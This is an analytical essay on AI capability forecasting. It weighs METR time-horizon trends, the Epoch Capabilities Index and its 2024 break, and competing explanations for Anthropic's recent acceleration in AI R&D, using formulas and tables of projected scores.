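In late November 2026, an independent check, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion about the slope. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, while this check carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

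The slope should be less sensitive than the level to errors in METR's human times. If those times were all half the true values, every horizon would double and the line would shift upward. Only a percentage error that varies with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, in which case their times would understate how long a typical professional needs. The public data can't rule this out. If the longest tasks take twice as long as METR estimates and its one-hour estimates are correct, the horizon has grown by one more doubling since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the doubling time is 76 days instead of 97.

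Redefining the horizon has a much bigger effect than reanalysing it. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the same data to find the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The new measure is the point where two logistic curves cross, one for the AI (*A*) and one for people (*H*):

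$$\ln t^* = \frac{\beta_A \ln h_A - \beta_H \ln h_H}{\beta_A - \beta_H}$$

If the two curves have similar slopes, the denominator is small, so a small improvement in the AI moves the crossing point a long way. With a β of 0.6 for the AI and 0.4 for people, each doubling of the AI's 50% horizon multiplies the crossing point by eight. The crossing point is relevant to when an AI becomes more reliable than a person, but its fast growth isn't evidence that the 50% trend is too slow.

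### The gap between benchmark and workplace

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that all of these trend lines are misleading, whatever their slope. Naam compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in their own research work. No one has run METR's tasks on all the models involved, so the comparison uses METR horizons converted from ECI scores. The converted 80% horizon at the frontier is 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which puts the workplace horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

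Part of that gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matches each company's data with its own model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, and even a factor of 33 is about five doublings.

The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is constant. If workplace horizons grow at the same rate as benchmark horizons, a factor of 33 is a level shift that delays each milestone by 20 months, at four months per doubling. If workplace horizons grow more slowly, the delay grows over time, and METR's slope is the wrong one to use for real work.

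Naam believes the second, because OpenAI's workplace horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The evidence is weak, because METR's trend predicts only about one doubling in four months, and METR found that fitting a different curve can by itself double an 80% horizon. Measuring the slope with any confidence would take a year or more of workplace data.

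Naam addresses three objections from critics in an addendum. The critics say that the ECI may not be the right measure to convert from, and that some of the workplace tasks may be impossible. They also say that Anthropic may be well ahead of the two companies whose data Naam uses, in which case we can learn little about the frontier from their workplaces.

The last reply could account for a lot. Suppose 15% of the tasks at a company are impossible whatever their length, perhaps because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, as in the earlier example, the 80% horizon drops from 71 minutes to 7, even though the model is no worse. But real work includes impossible tasks, so an employer who wants to know how often an AI will succeed should count them.

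METR did not expect its task times to match how long the same work takes in an office. It compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers with no background knowledge of a project, so someone who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a test.

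Some evidence supports treating the gap as a level shift. When METR studied other kinds of task in 2025, including self-driving and using a computer, the horizons differed greatly but seemed to grow along similar exponential trends. METR called the individual results fairly noisy, and most of the tasks still came from benchmarks. The faster pace since 2024 may also apply to a narrower range of tasks than the long-run trend. Epoch AI found its clearest accelerations in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, and METR's older tasks are mostly of that kind.

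In its November update, METR tried to cover the rest. According to Newsroom America, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. In another task, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from repeated failures of that kind, much as they couldn't tell from the exam scores of small language models when scores would start to rise.

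## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the 2024 acceleration

METR's trend comes from a few hundred tasks, mostly in software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines existing scores from around 40 benchmarks, so it is a broader check on whether progress sped up in 2024.

### Models and benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark can't track a long trend. Epoch AI explains that benchmark scores follow an S-curve with three regimes. Models far too weak for the test score no better than chance, scores rise steadily across models of about the right strength, and models far too strong all score close to 100%. Only scores in the middle regime show which of two models is better, and newer models are soon too strong to fall within it.

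The ECI links benchmarks of different difficulty, using models that have taken several of them. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score, as a fraction of the maximum, is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The approach comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. The slope sets how quickly scores rise, as two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4 show:

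| | WeirdML, a coding test (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI, a reasoning test (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | 35 | 13 |

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time.

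The ECI's units are arbitrary. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every benchmark's slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A model at 150 isn't 50% better than one at 100. These two anchors also set the rise between June 2024 and August 2025 at 20 points, or nearly 18 points a year, whatever the true pace was. For this reason, Epoch AI calls the absolute slope of the trend over time meaningless and treats only changes in that slope as informative. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon.

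### Eight points a year, then fifteen

Epoch AI first tested for a break by fitting two joined lines to 17 record-setting models, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. To extend the index back to December 2021 for this test, it included older models with as few as three benchmark scores, which brought the total to 149 models.

The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, a ratio of 1.9 with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. In a similar fit to METR's time horizon, the trend sped up by 40% in October 2024.

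The data ended in December 2025, so later models can test the fit. A single line through the same 17 records rises 10.9 points a year. Anyone who had extended both fits would have got these forecasts for the next records:

| Model | Single line | Two joined lines | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 153.2 | 157.7 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 154.0 | 158.9 | 158.6 |
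| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 155.5 | 160.9 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 156.9 | 162.9 | 162.5 |

The multi-regime fit clearly forecast better on this record. Its two joined lines missed by less than 1 point on average, while the single line missed by nearly 5. The actual scores come from a later version of the index, but recalculation has moved most recent scores by only about a point, too little to change the result.

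### Why the date of the break moved

Epoch AI's September 2026 fit, with slopes of 14 and 6 points a year, puts the change at September 2024 instead. Epoch AI sorted the models by kind rather than searching for a date, so the change falls when the first reasoning models came out. The earlier fit's 90% interval for the break ended on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before that release.

Much of the disagreement comes from the method. The first fit required the two lines to meet, so it couldn't represent a jump. If you extend the September 2026 line for reasoning models backward, it crosses the other line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. A fit without a jump has to start the steeper slope early to reach the level of the reasoning models by the time they appear. The first fit's interval accounted for chance variation in which models were in the data,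 but not for the possibility that the lines shouldn't meet.

The data also changed. In the first data set, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a score of 132.3 and a date in May 2024, four points above the record GPT-4o had set less than two weeks earlier. The later data list a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. Without the 132.3 score in May, the best date for a break would probably have been later. The oldest scores are even less certain. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5 ran from 104 to 122, and Epoch AI warned against reading much into estimates from before 2023.

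But progress may have sped up before September 2024. In Epoch AI's later data, the record for non-reasoning models rose by less than 1 point between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the following year, it rose by 11 points, reaching its new high with GPT-4.5. The slope of 6 points a year is an average of a nearly flat year and a fast one. The difference between the two years could come from an error in GPT-4's score alone. Its interval runs from 121 to 130, and a true value near 121 would make the first year's gain much larger. If the pattern is real, the arrival of reasoning models can't fully explain the acceleration.

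### Eight curves on four measures

In Chicago, Drake, Schofer and May judged seven traffic models mostly by how well the curves fitted. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* is the nearest equivalent for AI, and a better test, because it scored the curves on data they hadn't seen. It used four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
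- an index of mathematical ability, built from answers to individual questions in several benchmarks
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2

Each of the eight candidate curves gives a different forecast. Suppose a score starts at 120, reaches 132 after two years and 156 after four, so its growth doubles from 6 to 12 points a year. The table extends each curve from year 4. Here *t* is the time since the first observation, and the other letters are parameters.

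| Curve | Formula | After six months | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | 159 | 172 | 190 |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | *a* + *bt*, with its own *a* and *b* for each kind | 162 | 180 | 204 |
| One line or two joined lines, whichever has the lower BIC | *a* + *bt*, with a possible change in *b* | 162 | 180 | 204 |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | 163 | 185 | 216 |
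| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p* | 163 | 188 | 228 |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | 164 | 192 | 240 |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | 165 | 204 | 300 |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | 166 | 228 | infinite |

The single line is the least-squares fit to the three points. The rows with two lines assume a slope of 12 after year 2, and the power law assumes *t*₀ is close to zero.

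On the first three measures, where separate lines predicted best, reasoning models showed a jump and then a slope two to three times as steep. WeirdML V2 was the only measure on which progress didn't speed up. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This might explain the difference, because developers haven't aimed their recent training at such conditions.

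Release schedules could distort this test. If companies replace one large release with several small ones, the record gains points in that period, so errors there count for more. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis using only the main numbered releases from three companies. It also repeated it with daily values, including a version that filled the gaps between records with straight lines. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

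As in Chicago, a fit with a jump performed best. Edie's formula assigned traffic to a regime by density alone, whereas Epoch AI could usually tell from an AI model's design which line it belonged to. The labels aren't perfect, though, and for simplicity the September 2026 analysis counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

The result doesn't rule out a smooth acceleration. Epoch AI tested each ranking by dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily values, and ranking the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials was still counted among the best. Several accelerating curves met this threshold on each of the three measures.

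The illustration shows why six months is too short to separate the curves. Excluding the single line, the forecasts differ by only 4 points after six months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next record-setting reasoning model is about 8 points wide, so ordinary scatter can easily hide a 4-point gap. After two years, the same curves differ by 48 points. The test can therefore support the claim that a single line was too slow, but it is little help in choosing which faster curve to extend for several years. Its constraints also kept the smooth curves from bending downward, so none of them could have represented a gradual slowdown.

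Later data favour straight lines a little more. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An exponential like the one in the table, whose growth rate doubles every two years, would have raised the pace by about a third between those periods. Each rate depends on two scores, so this is only moderate evidence against the exponential and doesn't rule out a gentler curve.

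### Possible causes

The label "reasoning model" covers several changes that happened within a few months. Epoch AI lists more reinforcement learning after the initial training, models that write out their reasoning before answering, and more computing power used for each answer. Because the changes came together, the dates of the scores can't show how much each contributed.

Longer reasoning, higher spending per answer, and reinforcement learning could affect a forecast differently. Teaching models to reason at length is largely a one-time change, so on its own it would produce a level shift. Spending more on each answer can keep raising scores, but it makes every use of the model more expensive. Reinforcement learning could sustain a steeper slope as long as developers can keep scaling it up.

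Reinforcement learning best fits some details of the speed-up. It would explain why the speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it could also explain why some models without long reasoning improved quickly in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so strong at software engineering that some people suspected Anthropic had already trained it this way. That is only a guess, and developers also had reasons to improve their training data around the same time.

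### Does the scale have equal steps?

All of this assumes that a 10-point gain represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI holds that it does in theory, so going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the equal steps come from the formula, not the data.

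Counting each ECI point above 132.6 as 0.45 of a point removes the acceleration. The models stay in the same order, but the slope for reasoning models falls from 14.2 points a year to 6.4, the same as for other models. The new scale can predict exactly the same benchmark scores if every S-curve has a bend at 132.6.

The ECI excludes such bends by assuming that all benchmarks have the same curve shape, differing only in difficulty and slope. Benchmark data are too noisy to determine that shape. Lewis points out that when the paper behind the ECI replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was almost identical, with an *R*² of 0.868 compared with 0.864. Replacing one common shape with another would hardly change the overall trend, but letting the shape vary between benchmarks could change it a great deal.

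Benchmark makers introduced many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning from 2024 onward, just as models that were good at those things appeared. An index that increasingly relies on such tests might overweight the abilities that had just improved. Benchmarks from 2024 or later have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. METR's collection also changes from very short software tasks to longer ones near the level where its trend bends, so the two accelerations might partly reflect the same kind of change in the tests.

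Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The steeper slopes would also appear if the newer benchmarks really did separate models more sharply and the ECI correctly accounted for it. The slopes of older benchmarks may look shallow because recent models score near 100% on them, leaving little data to fit. Recalculating the index using only the older benchmarks would be a direct check, but Lewis didn't try this, reasoning that the sparser data could hide a real acceleration.

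I think the best reply is that the case for two regimes doesn't depend only on the slopes. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and GPT-4.5, a newer model without long reasoning, scored 137.6 two months later. Any rescaling that keeps the models in order can change the size of that gap but can't reverse it, so a single curve against date can't represent two kinds of model setting records at different levels at the same time. A different mix of benchmarks might still narrow or even reverse the gap, so this reply answers the objection about equal steps better than the one about the choice of tests.

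In forecasts for 2026, two lines predicted the index much better than one, which is another reason to keep the break. As with the time horizon, unequal steps matter less to someone who only wants to predict the next score. But such predictions depend on Epoch AI continuing to build the index in much the same way. If Epoch AI added a large group of unusual benchmarks, the trend might bend without any change in the pace of AI progress.

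### Late 2026: a new method and a high score

Epoch AI changed the method that autumn. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents a version meant to give better-justified uncertainty estimates. It keeps the same S-curve but produces a range of plausible values for each model's capability and reports the average. This allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Bogaart and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

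The new method's formula for random variation in scores can't handle exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes those scores to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises the effect of that choice at the top of the scale. On the S-curve, 99.9% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 22 points above. A model's other scores limit the effect of a changed one, and Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. But perfect scores are most common among the strongest models, which determine the slope of the record.

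On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. The trend that Epoch AI had fitted to reasoning models up to June gives 168 for that date, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of that trend and at the top of the interval. The two joined lines from the 2025 data give 169, and the single line gives 161.

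Astra was also above the trend, which doesn't reach 169 until December. Between Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, the record rose at about 27 points a year, nearly twice the earlier pace, although the change of method could account for about a point of the gain. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI could speed up progress by contributing to its own development, but caution that Fable 5.2 is just one data point.

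In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months. Real data are messier, and the interval for the date of the 2024 break was 17 months wide even with more than a year of later data. The record should reach about 188 in November 2027 if Fable 5.2 marks only a level shift, or about 202 if the slope has doubled.

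## Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025: two explanations

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 set ECI records in June and November 2026, and between those dates the record rose at nearly twice its earlier pace. Two scores are too few to show whether a new regime has begun. Anthropic has many more scores because it also tests unreleased models, and in 2026 it let METR study them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March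 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

### One line before October 2025 and one after

The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to a summary of one of Anthropic's technical documents, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, which Anthropic combines with Epoch AI's public data. Few scores link the two sets, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable. For example, Fable 5.2 scores more than 5 points higher on the AECI than on the ECI.

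To detect an acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR's ratio for the periods before and after October 2025 is 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the later slope at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

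METR's other reasonable analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the public models alone could support a different explanation, a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. Adding the latest internal models makes that explanation untenable and raises the ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

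Mixing public and internal dates could also distort the slope. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's public models are two to three months behind its internal ones. If the fit used public release dates for the early points and internal dates for the late ones, it could show 15 months of progress in 12. Even if the true pace were steady, that would produce a ratio of 1.25, so it could explain part of the acceleration but not most of it.

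The break may also include a jump. Anthropic fitted a line through its record up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, but the later Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it. This looks more like a jump from a larger model than like faster progress across Anthropic's models.

dprkay refitted METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The slope then rose by a factor of 1.63, or 1.69 if the change came ten weeks after the jump. For a forecaster the distinction is worth several points a year. If the old slope was 15, a slope 1.63 times as steep adds 24 points in a year, and a one-time jump of 5 brings the total to 29. The following year would add only 24.

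### Why METR credits AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. That fits a later disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, from 2025, is about five times that.

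Ruling out compute doesn't establish that AI caused the acceleration, and most of the other evidence isn't public. METR had to let Anthropic redact non-public information, and Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check the reasoning behind METR's judgement. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

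The public part of the evidence is mixed. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, dprkay counts two who mention hiring, one of whom calls it the biggest factor. Another favours an explanation that Anthropic redacted, labelled only as a non-AI factor. METR thinks non-AI factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, so its 80% applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the start of the break.

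The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic would meet the threshold if progress were twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI were a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

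METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public text, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with either conclusion.

### From a doubled pace to a compounding one

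Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her argument starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add:

$$g_{\text{total}} = g_{\text{algorithms}} + g_{\text{compute}}$$

If compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms must supply all the extra growth. If the two contributed equally before, doubling total growth requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If algorithms contributed twice as much as compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

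Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}.$$

With experiment compute unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the required speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.

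New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. This leads Cotra to a rough factor of 10 for the present. At that factor, each researcher would do ten days' work in a day, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

The table applies the same two formulas to other estimates of the acceleration, assuming that compute and algorithms previously contributed equally. It leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas.

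| Pace of overall progress | Pace of algorithmic progress | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Squaring magnifies any error in the ratio, so METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to a tenfold range of researcher speed-ups. The result also depends on the equal weights. If labour had a weight of two-thirds instead of one-half, doubling the overall pace would require a speed-up of 5.2 instead of 9. The calculation also assumes that each AECI point represents the same proportional gain in effective compute.

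A speed-up near 10 would be much larger than people outside Anthropic believed a few months earlier. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated in July that coding agents alone had sped researchers up more than twofold, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

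Cotra's next step matters most for choosing a trend line. If better AI makes researchers faster, and faster researchers make better AI, the trend line gets steeper as the score rises. Suppose a company's score is rising at 29 points a year and its pace doubles with every 29 points it gains. The first 29 points then take 8.7 months, the next 29 take 4.3, and the next 29 take 2.2. Because the intervals keep halving, their sum approaches 17.3 months, when the formula gives an infinite score.

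No real quantity does that, and a shortage of chips or ideas would slow the process first. But a forecaster who believed in the feedback would still be wrong to extend a straight line. Adding one more break would help only until the pace doubled again, so a single curve that steepens with capability would be a better choice. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

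### The same break at two companies

After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 break in the industry record came from OpenAI, whose models improved faster when it introduced reasoning models and then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in the public ECI without any internal models.

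If AI research assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first, nostalgebraist argues, some developer should now be moving at about four times the original pace. But each company has doubled its pace only once. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's doubling may therefore have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a year later.

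The industry record doesn't show this because it is the maximum over companies. Suppose company A starts at 130 and gains 6 points a year until year 1, and 12 points a year after that. Company B starts at 126 and gains 8 points a year until year 2, and 16 points a year after that.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Frontier | Frontier's gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 126 | 130 | |
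| 1 | 136 | 134 | 136 | 6 |
| 2 | 148 | 142 | 148 | 12 |
| 3 | 160 | 158 | 160 | 12 |
| 4 | 172 | 174 | 174 | 14 |
| 5 | 184 | 190 | 190 | 16 |

The frontier's slope doubles in year 1, when only A has sped up. B doubles its pace in year 2, but this doesn't affect the frontier at first because B is still behind A. The frontier bends again halfway through year 3, when B overtakes A, although neither company's pace changes then. This second bend raises the frontier's slope by only a third, even though both companies doubled their pace. A fast-growing company overtaking a slower-growing one would bend the frontier upward even if no company ever sped up.

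The growth rate of a total can also rise when each part grows at a steady rate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Throughout, OpenAI's revenue grew threefold to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold, so the total's growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose.

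The example may also explain why METR's ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included every developer. METR offers two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Under nostalgebraist's account, a third is that OpenAI's doubling had already raised the industry's slope before October 2025.

Some of Anthropic's own data support him. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises AECI scores that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December 2026. OpenAI's score rose from 127 with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 149 with o3 in April 2025, or about 24 points a year. Anthropic's rose from 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 140 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 15 points a year. So OpenAI was already improving almost as fast as Anthropic would after its own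 break, though each rate is based on only two scores.

The same figures are a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation. The Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 all had nearly the same pretraining loss, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The models' 10-point gain must therefore have come mostly from training after pretraining. Anthropic was already making progress this way months before October 2025, so his explanation works only if Anthropic scaled up this training much more steeply around then.

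### Answers from METR and from OpenAI's data

METR's finding about training compute directly tests nostalgebraist's idea of a late expansion of reinforcement learning only if METR counted reinforcement learning separately. Such an expansion should use more compute, but reinforcement learning started from a very small share, so a company could expand it enormously while total training compute stayed on trend. Mowshowitz quotes METR as having seen the training compute in each domain, including reinforcement learning. METR could therefore have tested the idea, but the public version doesn't give readers enough information to do so.

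The two accounts also agree more than the argument suggests. METR allows that something other than AI helped start the acceleration, and Cotra interprets the report to mean that AI is the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Reinforcement learning could have caused the break in late 2025, and AI assistance could have become the main cause of the faster pace during 2026. dprkay suspects something similar, with a ratio of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and 2 only recently. This change in cause might not produce a second visible break on a chart of one company's scores.

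A better test is whether OpenAI, which had its reasoning break in 2024, has sped up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the losses OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on a held-out sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since a break in February 2026, seven times as fast. Reinforcement learning can't explain the acceleration, because developers measure this loss before that stage of training begins.

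Besides AI assistance, another possible explanation is that OpenAI returned to training better base models after a pause. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, so OpenAI had gained almost nothing from pretraining over those releases. Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026 also had a much lower loss than its predecessors, according to Jiqizhixin (机器之心), so at least part of Anthropic's latest gain didn't come from reinforcement learning.

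OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that its researchers' use of coding tools and agents rose by about 900% from July. Code per contributor also rose steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) treats this as evidence against METR's conclusion, arguing that if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, one would expect a clear effect at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind.

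The flat number of experiments is weaker evidence against Cotra's argument than it seems, because her formula already assumes that compute limits experiments, and AI could help researchers choose better ones without running more. Still, the flat number is a reason to doubt that eight times as much code means close to eight times as much research.

### Forecasts for the next year

The two explanations imply different curves. The table shows how many points Anthropic's best model would gain on the AECI from late 2026 under each, using the earlier illustration for compounding.

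| Curve | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace resumes (15 points a year) | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 |
| New pace holds (29 points a year) | 14.5 | 29 | 43.5 |
| Pace doubles with every 29 points | 18 | 49 | infinite |

nostalgebraist's account fits the middle row, because OpenAI's slope stayed roughly constant after its break. It could also lead back toward the top row. That is what *METR Time Horizons*, the early-2026 forecast of a temporary speed-up, predicted, and dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of compute may already be too high to double again. Cotra's argument leads to the bottom row, though the true rate of compounding is unknown.

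The first check came in December. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* notes that Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A commenter puts the gain since Anthropic's best internal model of September at 4.5 points in about two months, close to the middle row. Compounding at the illustrated rate would have added 5.1 points in that time and a steady pace 4.8, so the check can't distinguish compounding from steady growth. Anthropic has published a score of 177.1 for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and the 2.3-point difference between their scores is about half the gain.

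The choice of curve already affects forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI has progressed 1.7 times as fast as before. They then forecast when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty, while their model of compounding progress gives a median of February 2027.

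Compounding explains only part of the difference, because the model also usually starts from a higher estimate of how good AI research judgement already is. The earlier date also depends on METR's attribution of the acceleration to AI. Before the report, the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories that matched the reported speed-up. If the acceleration came from reinforcement learning instead, they selected the wrong histories.

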